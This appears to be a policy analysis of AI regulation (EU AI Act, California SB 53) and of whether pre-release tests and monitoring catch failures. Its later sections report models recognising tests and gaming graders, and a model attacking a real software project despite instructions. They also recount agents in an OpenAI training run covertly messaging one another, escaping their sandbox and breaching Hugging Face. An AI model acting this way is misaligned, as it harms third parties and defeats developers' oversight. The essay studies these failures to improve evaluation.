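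### The EU AI Act from design to operation

The AI Act makes many of these routines legal requirements. It calls the developer of a system the "provider." It bans a few uses outright, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most alone. General-purpose models have their own rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients, so the heavy duties apply to the hospital's assistant.

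The provider's duties begin with risk management, which continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act therefore requires evaluation, but the provider chooses the measures and largely decides what score is good enough.

The next step is conformity assessment, in which the provider establishes before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the high-risk list, providers do this assessment themselves, which critics consider too lenient. Some biometric systems, and many products such as medical devices, need an independent assessor called a notified body. If the triage assistant also counts as a medical device, its provider follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, as the European Union's amendment confirms.

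The system must also record events automatically, and the provider and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short to compare triage decisions with diagnoses that doctors reach a year later.

According to the European Commission, once a system is in use, deployers ensure human oversight and monitoring, providers run a post-market monitoring system, and authorities supervise the market. The hospital would therefore watch how its nurses use the assistant, and the vendor would track the assistant's performance across all customers. The European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), Article 72 of the Act, requires the vendor to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The article mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so the vendor could struggle to fulfil this duty if hospitals do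 not share the later diagnoses.

Article 73, *Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a likely link to the system, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. Blue Note Logic's guide to these duties, also titled *Reporting of serious incidents*, lists a two-day limit for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under this article, providers of medical devices have to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. If the assistant is a medical device and a patient dies after it under-triages them, the report would normally go through the separate system for devices.

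### What applies in December 2026

Almost none of this binds the triage vendor yet, because the July amendment postponed the main high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Rules | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First bans; staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | Yes, with the knowledge duty now softened |
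| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Openness about AI use and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage | 2 December 2027 | No |
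| High-risk AI within regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

In practice, the duties to carry out post-market monitoring and report incidents probably also have to wait. They cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Formally, these duties have applied since August 2026, because their articles are outside the sections that the amendment postponed.

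A vendor that lawfully sells even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption is a poor fit for software whose performance drifts, because a triage assistant can get worse as the patients change even if its design stays the same. It also gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and delay major improvements afterwards.

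### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act currently has more force for frontier developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also prepare technical documentation, though open-source models have lighter duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests that try to make them fail. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

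The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how companies can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still demonstrate in some other way that it meets the duties. The July amendment notes that such codes do not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies, though providers may rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate.

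The Code also covers company organisation. Its eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk adequately. The company may use its own auditors or outsiders. This is a fair compromise between the two sides of the argument about paperwork, because the Code specifies who must hear the findings but not the methods for reaching them. However, a board that hears only from employees may get a flattering account.

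### California's SB 53

California's governor approved SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers "frontier developers," who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. It puts further duties on large developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

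A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must cover, among other things, capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. The developer may lower its standards, but it must then publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

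The duty to comply makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to word them cautiously. A company that promises a precise test can break the law by skipping it, while one that writes that it "may utilize" certain thresholds, as xAI did, has made little commitment that it could breach.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if somebody is injured or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

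The Hugging Face breach illustrates the gap. Accounts of it mention no injuries, so OpenAI could plausibly conclude that it had no duty to report the breach, unless the model also deceived the company in the way the law describes. An aviation regulator would want to hear about a near miss of this kind.

The law also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a serious danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

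These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. An engineer on another team who came across a concealed test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The criticism is fair, since people outside the safety team may be the first to learn that managers have ignored its advice.

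Only the Attorney General can sue, and penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for each violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may deter the largest developers more than the fine does.

### Trust, and how to verify

SB 53 follows a principle that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* summed up as "trust but verify." The reasoning is that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait for proof. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions. In return, they must disclose what they do and why they think it works, and public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules.

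*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group under Scott Singer that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026, examines how California's SB 53 is going. It notes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws. It identifies early choices that will shape the law for years: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

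The first two recommendations concern verification, the weaker half of the law. SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model. It requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part, but they could truthfully report that none did. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's drafts, shows that an earlier version required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its own safety protocol and sent a summary to the Attorney General. Legislators removed this requirement before the law passed.

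The idea has since returned. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Without audits, verification depends mainly on incident reports, whistleblowers and the threat of a lawsuit over false statements. Most outsiders can't see the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Annual summaries that omit company names will begin in 2027.

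The Carnegie group knows the subject well but is not fully independent of it. Since the group finished its work, one writer has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Bias in favour of Anthropic and OpenAI is less of a worry because the recommendations would bring them more scrutiny.

### New York, Illinois and the overall comparison

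*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 inspired both. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Shared rules on frameworks spare developers some duplicate work, but the approach in all three states depends on what companies choose to test.

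| Law | Evaluation | Monitoring | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Compels testing before sale; provider chooses the measures | Compels logs, a monitoring plan and incident reports; methods are open | Compels risk management and human oversight; provider largely judges acceptable risk |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (now) | Compels evaluation and adversarial tests; choice of tests is open | Compels serious-incident reports; signing the more detailed Code is optional | Compels risk reduction; assurance to the board comes through the optional Code |
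| California, SB 53 (now) | Compels large developers to disclose their approach and follow it; tests and outside assessors are open | Compels reports of critical incidents; routine monitoring is open | Compels published frameworks and whistleblower protection; thresholds and release decisions are open |
| New York and Illinois | Compels disclosure about safety practices | Compels incident reports | Compels safety frameworks |

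## Do test results predict how a system behaves in use?

All of these laws leave developers considerable freedom over how they test, so it matters a lot whether good results before release predict good behaviour afterwards. People who rely on tests and people who rely on monitoring disagree mainly about this. Monitoring only has to catch rare surprises if test results predict behaviour well. If they predict it poorly, a developer can pass every test and still know little about how its product will behave once it is sold.

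A test result may not carry over to use for four main reasons. The system may receive different inputs in use, or work in different surroundings. The model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The danger may also arise before there is a finished version to test. These problems need different remedies. More varied test questions, for example, do nothing about a danger that arises during training.

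### Different inputs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how these two models and four others did on tasks from Epoch's own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, despite their similar index scores. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

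The models' weaknesses help to explain the gap. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out, so they measure such things poorly. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark, as a school might teach to an exam.

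The index's error seems to vary between comparisons, which would make it hard for users to correct. For an earlier pair of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. In October, both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. The index therefore predicted that comparison well, but not the next one.

Epoch's tasks are still a test, and they cover the work of one small organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Both studies were meant to measure valuable professional work, but their results differ on which model does it better. A company choosing a model would learn more from 50 of its own tasks than from either ranking.

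Hospital software has a longer record of outside checks. The best-known is a 2021 study in JAMA Internal Medicine by Wong, Otles and colleagues, the source of the earlier figures on the Epic Sepsis Model. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported.

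### Different surroundings

Newer work on the same model suggests that the patients were only part of the problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about chance when they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Doctors' orders go into the patient's record, so the model could score higher by picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Those predictions count as correct in a test on old records, but they don't give a nurse an early warning.

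For chatbots and agents, the surroundings include the standing instructions and the software that runs the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured their effect and reported that adding the public ChatGPT product's instructions and supporting software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during a cyber test more than 100-fold (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). A test without them may therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to the public. But the developer's own staff often run the model without such protection, so a test that includes it may hide the danger to the developer.

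Test results can also understate what a system can do in use if testers limit its computing power. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computation changes its measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Testers with a tight budget will therefore underestimate what a wealthy attacker could get from the same model.

Systems also change the settings they work in. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that users adapt to a system's outputs and that users and the system can amplify each other's biases. For example, nurses who see a triage assistant propose level 3 all day may start writing notes that fit level 3, and a test set of cases from before the assistant was introduced would not include such notes.

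### A model that recognises the test

Products that behave well only under test existed before language models. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but polluted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, whereas a language model can learn to recognise one without anybody intending it.

Models have become more likely to recognise that they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, put the rate at 1–2% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in later experimental models (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, 2025). Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they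 increased that awareness. This is stronger evidence than the rates alone because it indicates that recognition affects what the model does.

Models can find clues that testers did not know they had left. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

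Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) conclude that evaluators should treat a test as a game against a model that may understand its situation. If being released would serve a model's goals, it has a reason to behave well whenever it can't rule out that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use, unless the model can't distinguish tests from use or would behave well anyway.

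### The UK institute's replays

After its cyber incident in July, AISI tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the moment just before the model submitted its harmful code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Because a model can process only so much text at once, software periodically replaces the record of its work on a long task with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the open internet.

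They then let the model continue, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its commands. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real changed its answers about the attack but didn't make it stop. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it usually stopped but continued in 3 of 25 runs.

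Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models, all from Anthropic. Even so, asking a model which actions would be wrong seems a poor way to predict what it will do 100 steps into a difficult task.

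The researchers also built 100 simulated cyber challenges to test whether the incident was a one-off. They gave each model an authorised target and a record of failed attempts, then counted how often it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
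| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models appear to have improved enormously after Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

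The zero for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring either. When that model held back, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks everything around it is simulated may attack because it expects to hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. However, the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the target was real, and Mythos 5 had also called its human target simulated in July.

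These two biases may help to explain why Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI's simulations but better in OpenAI's. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra used fake identities to deceive developers. The two sets of simulations also used different scenarios, so the biases may not be the cause. Only a record of what both models do in real work could show which test was the better predictor.

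Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in the original July test, which used real internet access with safeguards off. That is well below the 60% in simulation, but the simulated challenges started from a run of failures and covered many other situations. Both figures indicate that the behaviour was common under such conditions. Neither gives the rate among ordinary customers, whose tasks and safeguards differ.

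### Dangers that arise before there is a finished version

Apollo Research argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's account largely supports this. An internal research model was responsible for most of the breach, and the company never meant to release it, so no release test was due.

The trouble started during training on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents in a package manager, a service that supplies software to the sandboxes. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began using the service as a message board. On 26 May one of them used the service to reach the internet, and a month later agents had gained administrator rights over it. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted its cyber evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new board and internet access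 again.

The evaluation included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that were stuck began to look for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July one found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed. Over the next two days agents exploited unknown flaws in the company's systems and spread across several groups of its servers. OpenAI's security staff did not connect the activity to OpenAI's models until 20 July.

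A release test might have missed the problem anyway, since the public product's instructions and software suppress this kind of attack. But Apollo's argument doesn't show that testing in general was useless. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings and communicated without permission increasingly often as training went on. An evaluation halfway through could have measured the same trend. Fortune (2026) also reports that METR could not confidently assess the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol because it tried to cheat so often. Sol played a smaller part in the breach, so a test had picked up a related fault in at least one of the models involved.

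Some people at OpenAI also had warning signs in time. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. A better test would have given OpenAI one more warning, but it had already failed to act on several. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who may approve restarting a run.

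As a remedy, Apollo Research proposes that outsiders review training runs. Developers know their own runs best, but outsiders could pool their expertise in deception across several companies and report a conclusion without revealing trade secrets. This addresses the right stage of the lifecycle, but to have prevented the breach, the reviewers would also have needed someone at OpenAI who would stop the run when they asked.

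### Better tests

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that most of this evidence counts against unrealistic tests, or tests run only once and late, and that both problems can be fixed.

Testers can make tests more realistic by building them from real work, as Epoch did, or from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. They can also measure how realistic a test is by comparing how models behave in the test and in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, in ordinary work inside the company, models showed signs of mistaking the work for a simulation 0.76% of the time. If the same model shows such signs in 50% of test runs, the test contains clues that it is a test. If the two rates are close, the model's recognition of the test is less likely to be distorting the result.

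If researchers can't remove the clues, they can rerun the test while suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described, and see how much the result changes. That requires access to the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants deeper access for outside evaluators, and *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that they now lack the time and access to test rigorously. Until that changes, an outside evaluator's test that finds no problems deserves less confidence than the evaluator's independence might suggest.

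Developers can also repeat tests throughout a model's life. In 2024 AISI suggested testing whenever a model in training overtakes the best existing one, whenever a developer adds something significant such as web search, and whenever outside research makes it easier to draw out a model's abilities. If OpenAI had followed a schedule like this, it would have tested the research model well before July. But the Hugging Face breach took place during an evaluation, so a developer that tests earlier and more often also needs to contain its tests better.

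### Data that would measure predictive value

The third part of the defence is to compare forecasts with later use, but hardly anybody publishes such comparisons. For a good comparison, the developer has to write down a forecast rate for each kind of failure before release. After release, somebody has to measure the same failures, using the same definitions, in a random sample of real use, and record the system's version and settings. Otherwise a forecast might be wrong only because the standing instructions changed, a problem Williams and colleagues had.

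Failure rates range from common to very rare, so it makes sense to measure errors as ratios:

error = |log₁₀(forecast rate / observed rate)|

A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction scores 1. In the OpenAI study, the forecast for GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 21, so it scored about 1.3.

A forecast can be inaccurate and still be worth having if the alternative is worse. The natural alternative costs nothing: assume that the new version will fail as often as the old one did in use. The value that the tests add is then:

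value added = 1 − (average error of the test forecasts / average error of the free guess)

Suppose, using invented figures, that test forecasts for 20 kinds of failure have an average error of 0.3 (a factor of two), and guesses made without the tests have an average error of 0.5 (a factor of about three). The value added by the tests is then 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. A value of 0 would mean that the developer could have predicted these failures just as well without the tests. With such figures for a dozen releases from several companies, people could debate how far to trust tests for each kind of failure, rather than testing in general.

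The two sides would have to agree on definitions first. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. They were using different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have settled the argument.

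Even good data would be incomplete, because developers don't release the models that do worst in testing. Nobody will learn how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with the public, or be able to check whether the tests that stopped its release were right. Because the record will contain only models that passed, it will be more useful for finding tests that are too lenient than tests that are too strict. Hospitals can partly avoid this problem by using shadow mode, in which a system that did badly in testing runs on real cases without affecting care.

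Forecasts of the most severe harms are even harder to check, because no one should wait for enough catastrophes to calculate a rate. Developers would have to compare their forecasts with milder events that could lead to such harms, such as an agent probing a network it was told to leave alone. OpenAI's training records contained many of these milder events before July, and a forecast of their frequency could have been checked within weeks.

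## Can monitoring see enough to catch what testing missed?

Checking a forecast of failures requires a record of the failures that follow. The claim that monitoring can make up for weak tests depends on the same records, which are often late, incomplete or held by a company that can't share them. Each of these problems has a partial remedy, but all the remedies have drawbacks.

### Correct answers that arrive late or never

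To count the triage assistant's errors, the hospital has to know how urgent each patient's case was. A later diagnosis may reveal this, but some diagnoses will be missing, and not at random. A patient whom the assistant ranks too low may go home without the test that would have exposed the error, then fall ill and go to a different hospital.

The usual remedy is for clinicians to review a random sample of cases. In an invented example, they review 100 a month, the normal rate of under-triage is 5%, and the hospital investigates whenever they find ten or more under-triaged cases. If the rate stays at 5%, chance will trigger an investigation in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. If the rate doubles to 10%, the hospital will investigate in about 55% of months, which gives it a 91% chance of noticing within three months. At 15 minutes a case, the review takes 25 hours of clinicians'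 time every month.

Small groups of patients are harder to protect this way. If a tenth of the sample are children, reviewers see ten of them a month. If the children's error rate doubles, reviewers would see, on average, one error a month instead of one every two months. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a May 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists open research questions that include how to audit subgroups when correct answers are late or sparse, and which measurements should trigger action.

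### Split logs, privacy law and contracts

Evidence about a single patient may be spread across several companies. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 85% of the hospitals using generative AI in 2025 had tools from third-party developers, and 61% had tools from the company that supplied their electronic records. Some hospitals don't know whom to ask for logs. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

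A hospital's contracts can require each supplier to log the same case number and hand over its records after a fault. This takes lawyers and storage, and a small rural hospital has little bargaining power over a large vendor. A common log format would spread the cost. A participant in workshops run by Rao and colleagues called for standards that work across providers.

Rao and colleagues cite research on how other contracts, in which a developer promises privacy to its business customers, may stop it from sharing what it learns. An agent's logs are especially hard to make anonymous because the times of its actions can help identify its user.

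To get round this, the customer can run the check on its own computers and send back only the totals. The triage vendor would learn that errors rose in March, but its engineers couldn't read the cases to find out why. The hospital could ask some patients for permission to share their full records with the engineers, but the patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

### Models on private machines

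The developer of an open-weight model gets no logs from private machines, but the people running the model may have them. A hospital that runs such a model on its own servers has a complete record and can read it without an outside company's permission, so it may be able to monitor the model better than a hospital that rents a hosted one.

The gap is most serious when the person running the model is also the one misusing it. One workshop participant said that people can retrain models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for this. Websites that distribute modified models can check what they host, and platforms can check uploads for illegal images. These checks catch some of the harm, but they also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and they rarely reveal which model produced the material.

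### Harms spread across many records

Suppose the assistant under-triages 5% of men and 6% of women. A nurse who reads any one of these cases will see only an ordinary misjudgement. Reviewers would need about 8,100 cases of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A hospital that reviews 100 cases a month would take more than 13 years to collect them, and its vendor would have replaced the model many times by then.

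Fifty hospitals that pooled their reviews could finish in a little over three months. They would have to agree on what counts as under-triage, use the same version of the assistant and find a lawful way to share the results. Pooling doesn't help detect harms that don't appear in any record, such as nurses gradually losing the skill to triage without the assistant. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* calls for research on how to measure that loss too.

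### What 480 public incidents reveal

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) examined whether the duties meant to catch such failures work in practice. It compared real incidents with the requirements of the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary framework and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, the researchers first selected 1,123 that were relevant to the governance of systems in use. They then removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other poor fits, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026.

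Software searched the reports for keywords, such as terms for a recall or an investigation, and combined the results with details such as how each incident was discovered. For each duty that applied, it classified the incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases brought the other 95% to light. The researchers who reviewed the incidents found no evidence in 77.1% of them of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires, and counted this as non-compliance. Organisations recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents, but typically after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

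It would be a mistake to conclude that monitoring misses 95% of failures. The database relies on news reports, and a fault that a company finds and quietly repairs seldom makes the news. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and a little algebra gives an idea of its possible size. Let m be the share of all faults that monitoring catches first. Let r be how many times likelier a fault is to enter the database if outsiders find it first. External detections outnumber internal ones by 19 to 1, so:

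r × (1 − m) / m = 19, which gives m = r / (r + 19)

| How much likelier an outsider's find is to enter the database (r) | Share of faults that monitoring catches first (m) |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% |
| 19 times | 50% |
| 171 times | 90% |

Nobody has measured r. A value of 19 is plausible because few companies have to publish the faults they find, so the 95% figure is compatible with monitoring that catches half of all faults. It's also compatible with much better or much worse monitoring.

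The 77.1% figure does not measure how many companies broke the law. None of the incidents could have breached Article 72, because the study dates from May 2026 and the article did not apply until August 2026 at the earliest. The article also covers only high-risk systems within the EU's jurisdiction, yet the calculation includes all 480 incidents. For the GDPR, the researchers counted only the 219 incidents they judged it to cover.

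The figure mostly measures what reporters chose to mention. A journalist covering a chatbot's dangerous advice has little reason to ask whether the company has a monitoring plan. When assessing GDPR compliance, the researchers classified 92.2% of the applicable incidents as lacking enough evidence. If they had treated missing evidence of monitoring the same way, the Article 72 non-compliance rate would have been far lower.

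Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a different comparison. They classed 87.5% of internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of externally detected ones, and recommend that organisations start with internal monitoring. They caution that 24 incidents is a small sample and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that they counted how an incident was detected as part of the evidence that monitoring existed, so much of the gap results from how they coded the incidents.

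The same percentages imply that about 45 incidents showed some sign of monitoring, and that outsiders were the first to detect 24 of them. This count is also biased towards newsworthy failures, and nobody has yet checked the keyword coding against experts' judgement. But the count suggests that an organisation can have monitoring in place and still learn of a failure from somebody else.

### How many organisations monitor their systems

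Surveys avoid the bias of the news, but they depend on what organisations report about themselves. Huang and colleagues found that 58.1% of US hospitals using machine learning in 2024 evaluated and monitored it after installation, while 70.7% had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models. The survey asked about evaluation and monitoring together, so a hospital that reran one old test after a year could truthfully have answered yes.

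Interviews suggest that much of this work is limited. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, lawyers and other experts. Nearly all knew that models get worse over time, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining models, even at large academic hospitals. One informatics chief recalled that five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the first improvement was to check once a year.

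Most of the failures that interviewees described were found by chance or through improvised checks. In one hospital, a laboratory computer system, which may not have used AI, produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals have some incentive not to look for failures, because courts do not always hold an institution liable for harm it says it never knew about. The study included 21 people, recruited partly through personal contacts, so it can't establish how common any of this is. Its findings are broadly consistent with the survey if many of the hospitals that answered yes do little more than an occasional check.

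The evidence on companies is weaker. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers the public disclosures of 2,972 companies. Of these, 43.7% said they had an AI strategy, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Companies disclosed policies and committees more often than evidence of monitoring. Some may monitor their systems without disclosing it.

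Trends Research cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small companies did. The survey is probably Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, which recruited 351 people through newsletters, industry partners and online adverts. Readers of AI newsletters are likely to be more interested in the subject than most managers, so the true figures could be lower.

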